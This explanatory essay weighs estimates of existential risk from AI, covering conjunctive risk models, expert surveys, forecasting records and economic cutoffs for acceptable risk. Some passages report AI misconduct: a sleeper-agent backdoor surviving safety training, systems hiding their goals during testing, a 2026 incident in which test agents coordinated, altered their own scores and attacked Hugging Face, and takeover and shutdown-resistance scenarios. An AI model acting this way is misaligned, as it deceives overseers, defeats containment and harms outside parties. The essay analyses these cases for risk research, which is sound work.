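*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes models in which disaster requires several conditions together from models in which any one condition is enough. Carlsmith's model is of the first kind. Cappelen and colleagues focus on survival, but their model is also of the first kind because destruction requires all four layers to fail.

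Some models list the steps that lead to doom and others list the steps needed for survival, and the choice between them can affect an estimate more than people's beliefs about AI. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps might give each a 50% chance. If doom requires four things to go wrong, they get a 6% chance of doom. If survival requires four things to go right, they get a 6% chance of survival and a 94% chance of doom. Those four things might be that researchers find an alignment method, they find it in time, every important developer uses it, and nobody uses the resulting AI for a catastrophic war. Which model is right depends on how the world works, and in particular on whether one success could save humanity or one failure could destroy it.

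Yudkowsky argues more generally that estimates like Carlsmith's commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his reasons. When people estimate the probability of each step, they don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Trump got through them, and each success should have made the next one look more likely.

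An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with each of the four layers failing 90% of the time, or safe, with each failing 10% of the time. Each layer then has a 50% chance of failing on average, and multiplying these together gives a 6% chance that all four fail. The correct answer is 33%, the average of 66% in the dangerous world and 0.01% in the safe one. The 50% figure is too low for the later layers because, if the first layer fails, the world is probably the dangerous one. The chance that the second fails is then 82%, and if the first three fail, the chance that the fourth does too is about 90%.

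Carlsmith knew of these problems. He shortened his argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to his six original numbers. His better reply is that estimating the risk in one step has problems too, because people can overlook how many things have to happen. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of people who get through each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

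So the objection is a good reason to check whether the probabilities are conditional, but not to stop multiplying them. It also gives some reason to think that multiplying many middling probabilities gives too low an estimate. Carlsmith agrees that his total is a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true.

### Whether training produces the intended goals

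In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody chooses the goals it ends up with. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. That left us with a taste for sweetness, which we can now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a small example of the same problem.

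Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, argue the opposite in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Evolution could not look inside a brain and correct it, but developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Training uses this access to adjust the numbers that contributed to bad behaviour. Belrose and Pope also argue that because human writing is full of human values, AI systems learn those values well before they can do anything very dangerous.

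Carlsmith's position is in between. He worries that training selects for good behaviour without giving developers direct control over a system's goals, but he also finds it plausible that strongly penalising any visible power-seeking would help a lot. Developers can only penalise the power-seeking they detect, however. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument with a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system with bad goals and this knowledge could behave well throughout testing.

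Hubinger and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. This is good evidence that safety training can leave a hidden flaw in place, but the researchers had put the flaw there on purpose, so we can't infer from it how often one would arise by accident.

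### Whether methods carry over, and how many tries there are

Even if developers can align today's systems, the same methods might fail on stronger ones. Hubinger takes this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers current models fairly well aligned, but people can still check most of what those models do. He expects the hard part to come when systems are much smarter than the people supervising them, so polite and helpful behavior from today's chatbots is weak evidence against his view.

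Optimists reply that nobody has to jump from today's models to superintelligence, because each generation could help supervise a slightly more capable one. How reassuring this is depends on how reliable each step is and whether people can recover from a mistake. If alignment had a 98% chance of carrying over each time and a single failure were fatal, it would have a 67% chance of lasting 20 generations. If developers could notice a failure and go back to the previous generation, the chance would be far higher.

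Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to get a second chance if alignment fails. Engineers normally learn by watching things break, but they can safely test only an AI that is too weak to take over. The first AI that could take over is therefore in a different situation from every system they have tested, and if the method fails then, nobody is left to improve it. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve if something breaks far from Earth.

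Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would get many chances to correct alignment failures. AI systems might steal money, manipulate people or seize infrastructure, and people might still contain these failures as they grew more severe. After each incident, companies could recall products and governments could pass laws. This process could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to react, if careful developers can't compete with reckless ones, or if systems behave well for years because open rebellion isn't yet worth the risk.

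Yudkowsky and Soares's view that there is only one critical try is strongest if an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. Aaronson finds this the hardest part of their story to accept. In their story, an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth within hours or days. He suspects there must be practical bottlenecks along the way. Bottlenecks would give people more time, but that would help only if somebody noticed the problem and acted. A slower takeover could still succeed if the AI hid its aims until it had enough power.

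Safety work that prevents a small AI disaster could make a larger one more likely by removing a warning that might have led to restrictions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety tool that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should allow such disasters, and preventing any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban. But someone who thinks alignment is very unlikely to succeed will value a warning more, while someone who expects developers to learn from each failure how to fix the next will mostly want fewer failures.

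### Whether AI can do the alignment research

AI might be able to solve alignment if people can't do it in time. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, led a project at OpenAI based on this idea. He and Ilya Sutskever announced it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a lot of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems. People would then have to align only the first automated researcher themselves, and their work would be easier because checking a proposal is often easier than inventing one.

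Yudkowsky and Soares think this plan is circular. An AI that could work out how to align superintelligence would have to understand minds, deception and strategy extremely well, so people would need to have aligned it before they could trust its answer. A weaker AI would be safe to use but couldn't solve the problem. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI could be capable enough to help and still weak enough to be safe. It is also about whether people can recognise a correct solution, because a flawed alignment method might look fine until the system it was meant to control became powerful enough to resist.

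The same progress in AI can push two people's estimates in opposite directions. Better automated research is good news to anyone who expects it to speed up alignment at least as much as everything else. Someone who thinks people can't judge its results will expect it mainly to make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

### Why knowing more and arguing more haven't settled it

Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether sceptics don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

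*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and were more worried. In the whole sample, 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 43% thought the catastrophic risks were overstated. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, evidently including many who thought they were overstated.

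Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many different goals. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and the paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it at all. Respondents' beliefs varied somewhat with their knowledge. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

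Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were only slightly more likely to reject the claim that the risks are overstated (the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, and their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the comparison included only seven of them. Reading a short passage about AI, most of which warned of its dangers, hardly changed respondents' opinions.

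A much longer attempt at persuasion had a similar result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed sharply discuss the question for eight weeks. The concerned group were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

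The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

However, the two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including very low wellbeing and a large fall in population. The sceptics put the risk of these at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the disagreement must then be about how quickly AI will transform the world and how bad the result will be, rather than whether AI could ever do great harm. The sceptics assumed that such changes usually take a long time, and wanted strong evidence before accepting a detailed story about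 an unprecedented disaster. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, since his own argument strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He also notes that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, which may have influenced him in ways he can't easily correct.

### How each side can read the evidence of 2026

In August 2026 METR and OpenAI both reported on the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test of AI agents' hacking abilities. METR found that agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated with one another, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test would score them.

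People on the concerned side see this as an early and fairly clear case of what they predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack a real company. They did it because it seemed useful for another goal, and the barriers that should have contained them failed. The behavior had escalated from models altering their own test scores, as in the runs described earlier, to agents attacking outsiders. If more capable systems respond to their training in the same way, the damage could be much greater.

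An optimist can point out that people discovered and investigated the attack, and that OpenAI paused some of its training. Carlsmith's hopeful scenario begins this way, with a failure serious enough to prompt changes but far below his trillion-dollar mark. The agents were apparently trying to find out how a test worked, and a bad habit learned in training is a more believable explanation for that than a secret plan to take over the world. But the danger in Carlsmith's argument comes from systems that seek power as a means to some other goal, so the concern doesn't depend on such a plan.

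The attack is therefore stronger evidence that today's training produces unintended behaviour than that people will be unable to correct it. It is also evidence against the view that capable agents would stay within their limits by default. How much it should raise an estimate of extinction risk depends on the later steps, and one contained attack provides little information about those.

The most direct evidence for the other side also appeared in August, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is a small version of what Leike hoped for. If AI can do this kind of work reliably, alignment research need not be limited by the small number of people who can do it, and it could speed up as AI development does.

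Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still applies, because researchers can only tell that a failure has become less severe if they can recognise and measure it. Yudkowsky and Soares most fear failures that a system hides from its supervisors, or that appear only once it is powerful enough to resist correction. Ten successes on measurable problems make it more plausible that AI can help with alignment in systems people can still check. A harder test would be to take a model more capable than the automated researchers, plant failures in it that they don't know about, and see whether they find the failures and whether their fixes still hold in situations they never examined.

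## Whether such probabilities can guide decisions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, two groups discussed existential risk from AI for eight weeks and ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. When informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 150 and neither side can show that the other is wrong, a government might wonder whether to use either number.

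Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies relying on them. But they argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, especially when the limits burden some people more than others, as restricting the open release of AI models would. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, and none of these works for extinction by AI.

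### Past cases and theory

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters call a set of comparable cases a reference class. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

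They accept that this is a matter of degree. Governments plan for nuclear war even though only one war has involved nuclear weapons. The objection is also stronger against some steps of an argument like Carlsmith's than against others. Companies have often released profitable products despite known dangers, and there are now many examples of AI agents doing things nobody intended, but none of an AI system taking power from humanity. Past cases can therefore inform some of Carlsmith's probabilities but are almost no help with the last two.

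A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this brain comparison much less reliable than the asteroid model, and the comparison doesn't cover loss of control.

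This is a sound criticism of anyone who claims precision. Carlsmith's six steps show what follows from his probabilities, but the probabilities are judgements. Very low estimates have the same weakness. Without past cases or a theory, nobody can show that the risk is 10% or that it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set aside the possibility that forecasts are too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. But who has to justify a policy doesn't affect how large the risk is.

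### Whether anyone can check a forecaster's skill

A forecaster's good record may not be enough reason to trust an estimate they can't explain if the event is unlike those they have predicted before. Few people would believe someone with a good record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is also too different from anything forecasters have practised on.

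They add a statistical argument about two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. On the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, F would need about a hundred million. So a forecaster could have an excellent record and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers.

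But these huge numbers depend on how the test is designed. F and G answer different questions, which adds noise, and only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 rare events. If 1% is right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. If the true probabilities are closer to one in a million, almost certainly none will. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a gross exaggeration. They couldn't show whether skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures carries over to AI, so that part of the objection still stands.

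Estimates of small probabilities are also prone to error. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the 2022 tournament, adds that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. By asking about such probabilities, a survey about extinction may lead people to give them too much weight.

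### Deciding without a number

Someone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide. The patient in the earlier example stood to gain 10 years from a drug or lose 40, and had a risk cutoff of 20%. A doctor who calls the risk unknowable and prescribes the drug anyway helps the patient, on average, only if the risk is below 20%. Similarly, a government that lets a company build superintelligent AI is acting as if the risk were below its cutoff, and one that forbids it is acting as if the risk were above. Neither has to believe a particular number, and either might have other grounds, such as a right to do research. But if a government wants the best result for people, its choice is only as good as the claim about risk that it implies.

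Narayanan and Kapoor make their own claim about existential risk when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. A reader of their essay objected in a comment that anyone who finds such forecasts unreliable can't be confident in that claim either.

They recommend choosing policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies might be one, since it also prevents ordinary theft, which people can support without estimating P(doom). The same reader adds that the policies should also be good if the risk is high. Some decisions, possibly including whether to start a particular training run, have no option that is good in both cases.

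Narayanan and Kapoor mainly worry about governments putting invented numbers into expected-value calculations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify drastic measures. Their worry is a good reason to ask where the 1% came from, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers help people communicate. Lina Khan, while she headed the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk of doom at only 15%. They would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. But without the number, people would not have known how high she thought the risk was.

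Another commenter points out a more serious gap, which is that P(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, and a government needs to know this to choose a policy. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about a ban because one thinks it would halve the risk and the other thinks it would let a less careful country take the lead.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

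Researchers can at least check the forecasts whose deadlines have passed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
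|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. But neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 32 times the amount actually captured.

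Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, though the superforecasters did worse on AI. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that anyone who uses the tournament's extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, because earlier research had found that superforecasters predict better than experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula either.

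The institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

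Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones to forecasts of extinction, because the answers arrive sooner and the events are less unusual. Milestone forecasts are easier to check, but forecasters have still found them hard to get right. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

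The speed of AI progress is only one part of an extinction estimate. In Carlsmith's argument, it most directly affects the probability that dangerous systems become feasible by 2070, which he put at 65%. Raising this to 100% and keeping his other estimates fixed would increase his total from about 5% to about 8%. Faster progress might also make the later steps more likely by leaving less time for alignment research, but we can't tell from a benchmark score how much more likely.

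The institute also found that participants with more accurate short-run forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so nobody can yet use the tournament's results to choose between 0.38% and 3%. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The next large group of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030.

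### Averaging 1% and 40%

Someone who has weighed all this evidence may still be unsure whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose they think each is equally likely, and that building advanced AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 40% risk if it is hard. The overall risk is the average of the two, or 20.5%.

This figure is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product, is about 6%. It gives much more weight to the low figure and would be zero if that figure were zero, no matter how high the other was.

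A simple game shows which is right. Each round, a player tosses a coin to choose between two bags of 100 balls, one with a single black ball and the other with 40, and draws one ball. Over 1,000 rounds, the player would draw about 5 black balls from the first bag and 200 from the second, for a total of about 205 rather than about 60.

The difference can change a decision. If the patient had these beliefs about the drug, the expected result would be a gain of 9.5 years in the easy case and a loss of 10 years in the hard case. The average is a loss of three months, so the patient should narrowly refuse, consistent with a 20.5% risk being just above the 20% cutoff. With the geometric mean, the expected gain would be almost 7 years, and the patient would take the drug.

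The geometric mean is useful for combining different people's forecasts of the same event. Forecasters apply it to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On many ordinary questions this has worked better than the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. For the 20% and 0.12% from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it gives 1.7%, while the arithmetic mean is 10%. No one can test which method works better for extinction. But once a person has decided how much credence each possibility deserves, only the arithmetic mean, weighted by those credences, is consistent with the rules of probability.

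### Bates's 1.6%

Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reached a much lower estimate than most by accounting for the spread in people's answers. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence and left out deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds across all runs corresponds to a risk of 1.6%.

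The low answers matter so much because the probabilities are multiplied, so a later high answer can't make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change it.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we haven't seen any aliens. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but finding none wouldn't be surprising. The average misleads here because it is a number of civilisations, not the probability of finding one. Averaging probabilities of catastrophe doesn't cause this problem, because the result is itself the probability of catastrophe.

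Bates's own results show that this probability can't be 1.6%. The 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points on their own, and the arithmetic mean of all the runs is about 9.7%. (The 18.7% is higher because Bates averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.)

Simulating the spread doesn't lower the mean either. Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The overall probability is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. Three of the four are below 10%, so Bates is right that most of the possible worlds can be fairly safe. But the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 50%.

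The simulation also treats the steps as independent, which Bates lists as a weakness. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, and mixing different people's answers loses this connection. That makes the total too low, as in the earlier example of the safe and dangerous worlds. A few respondents also have a large effect on the headline figure. When Bates reran the simulation without outliers, the figure rose to about 7%.

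### When the spread matters

Bates is right, however, that an average leaves out useful information. Suppose a test could show whether the drug's risk is 1% or 40%. If it is 1%, the patient takes the drug and gains 9.5 years on average. If it is 40%, the patient refuses and loses nothing. The two results are equally likely, so the test is worth 4.75 years. A test that is right only 80% of the time would still be worth 2.8 years. But if the patient already knew that the risk was exactly 20.5%, a test would be worth nothing, even though the average risk is the same.

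Economists call this gain the value of information. It explains why someone who wouldn't build advanced AI at a risk of 20.5% might still pay a lot for research into whether alignment is easy. The research has this value only if its results could change the decision and would arrive before the decision becomes irreversible. The uncertainty must also be about something people can find out. If the 20.5% came from pure chance, research could not distinguish a safe case from a dangerous one.

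Bates therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to stay safe. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI roughly as governments now treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. A plan designed for the average risk might suit neither world. Bates thinks it is especially worth studying whether people could contain a misaligned AI before it took power, because this was one of the questions whose answers best separated the two kinds of world in the simulation.

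### Using a range instead of a number

The even split between 1% and 40% is hard to justify. Someone might think the risk lies somewhere in that range but have no basis for giving any part of it more weight than another. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single one. An even split instead gives a single credence of 20.5%.

A range is enough to decide when all of it lies on one side of the cutoff. Someone whose range is 1% to 40% can go ahead if their cutoff is 50% and should stop if it is 0.5%. If their cutoff is 20%, the range isn't enough to decide, and they are in the same position as the hesitant pessimist described earlier.

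*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on the lower end of such a range. It argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies precautions, so people who agree that the chance is at least 1% don't have to settle whether it is 5% or 50%. A commenter disputes both the probability and the conclusion. The conclusion needs a separate argument, since a 1% risk might justify more safety research without justifying a ban.

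The gap between the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, matters only to people for whom the highest acceptable risk lies between them. Someone who would accept at most 0.1% would stop on either estimate, and someone who would accept 25% would go ahead on either. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that fit many estimates follows the same logic, provided that high estimates are among them.

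People who give a range still have to defend its ends, which can be as hard as defending a single number. A range from 0% to 100% can't settle any decision that depends on the risk. But usually only one end needs a defence. If someone's cutoff is 0.1%, their decision depends on whether the risk could be lower than that, and it makes no difference whether the upper end is 10% or 90%.

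## The highest risk worth taking for growth and longer lives

Some people simply state a cutoff. In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, and people kept telling him that systems like ChatGPT were too dangerous to develop. Curiosity and wonder were central to his reply, since an AI clever enough to be terrifying might also prove the Riemann hypothesis or explain what came before the Big Bang.

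His 2% is an intuition about how much risk knowledge alone is worth. Someone who also expects AI to cure diseases might accept more, and someone who doesn't care about the Riemann hypothesis might accept almost nothing. One reader objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below about 30%, so a 2% cutoff should have made him want to stop.

Other readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the risk. Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said this. He then separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". Because his estimate was about equal to his cutoff, the Faust parameter alone would have left him undecided. But the parameter's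 definition leaves out the chance that AI saves humanity, and that chance gave him a further reason to go ahead.

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson explained, not very seriously, that his cutoff was the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might. Giving the two views equal credence would instead put the risk at 25%, more than twelve times his cutoff.

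### What people pay to stay alive

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tried to derive a cutoff for acceptable risk from the value people already put on their lives. He started from about $10 million per life, a typical figure for American government agencies deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

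A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio largely determines the results.

Jones first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for every year people use it. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". One more year of use makes everyone 10% richer from then on, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing a life worth six times consumption, an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption. The gain exceeds the loss, so people should use the AI.

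They shouldn't use it forever, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people have more of it.

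If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises very slowly. It reaches ten only once consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years of growth at 10% and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, people should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

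If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from one year of use is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%. People should then never start, whatever γ is. The loss and the gain are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, which is 10% divided by six. Under log utility, the best total risk drops from 33% at a yearly risk of 1% to about 10% at 1.5%, and to zero just above 1.7%. So a planner who assumes log utility would need to know the yearly risk to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate it that well.

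The calculation also uses an average person, but poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the average, so they would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. For someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years' consumption, and the limit is 0.8%.

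### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

The acceptable risk is much lower for γ = 2 because wellbeing then has a ceiling. Jones's model assigns death a wellbeing of zero and sets today's average consumption to 1. Someone who consumes c has a wellbeing of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption. No amount of wealth can raise it above 7, a property economists call bounded utility. If the alternative were to live at today's standard forever, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%.

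The value of wealth has a ceiling only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth is infinitely good, so it justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1.

However, the evidence for such values comes from how people treat ordinary changes in income, and nobody has observed people who consume a thousand times today's average. A ceiling is plausible if extra money only buys more of what people already have. If it bought something new that people valued as highly as life, the formula could badly underestimate the gain. A much longer life would be one such good, and Jones treats it separately.

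### A single gamble

To avoid having to invent a yearly risk, Jones then works out a cutoff for a risk that people take only once. With probability δ, everyone dies as soon as the AI is in use. With probability 1 − δ, everyone survives and enjoys the benefits. Let U stand for the total wellbeing of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The cutoff is therefore

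δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

In the simple case of the earlier patient, who had 40 years left and could gain 10 more, the cutoff was 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year and that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Wellbeing loses a further 1% of its weight each year, after allowing for births. With γ = 2, U(without AI) is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

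Infinite wealth from the first day would give 350 and a cutoff of 7.1%. The cutoff is half the 14% above because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway, which leaves less for AI to add.

The table gives the cutoffs from Jones's working paper. A journal version followed, Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
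|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If AI brings only growth, the cutoff depends far more on γ than on the amount of growth. Going from γ = 2 to almost log utility at 10% growth raises the cutoff by thirty percentage points, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption with γ = 2 raises it by about two.

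The highest risk worth taking also depends on the value of a year of life. In a later paper, Jones used a higher figure for average American consumption, $56,000. Each remaining year of a life valued at the same $10 million is then worth only about 4.5 years' consumption, and the highest risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to about 6%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

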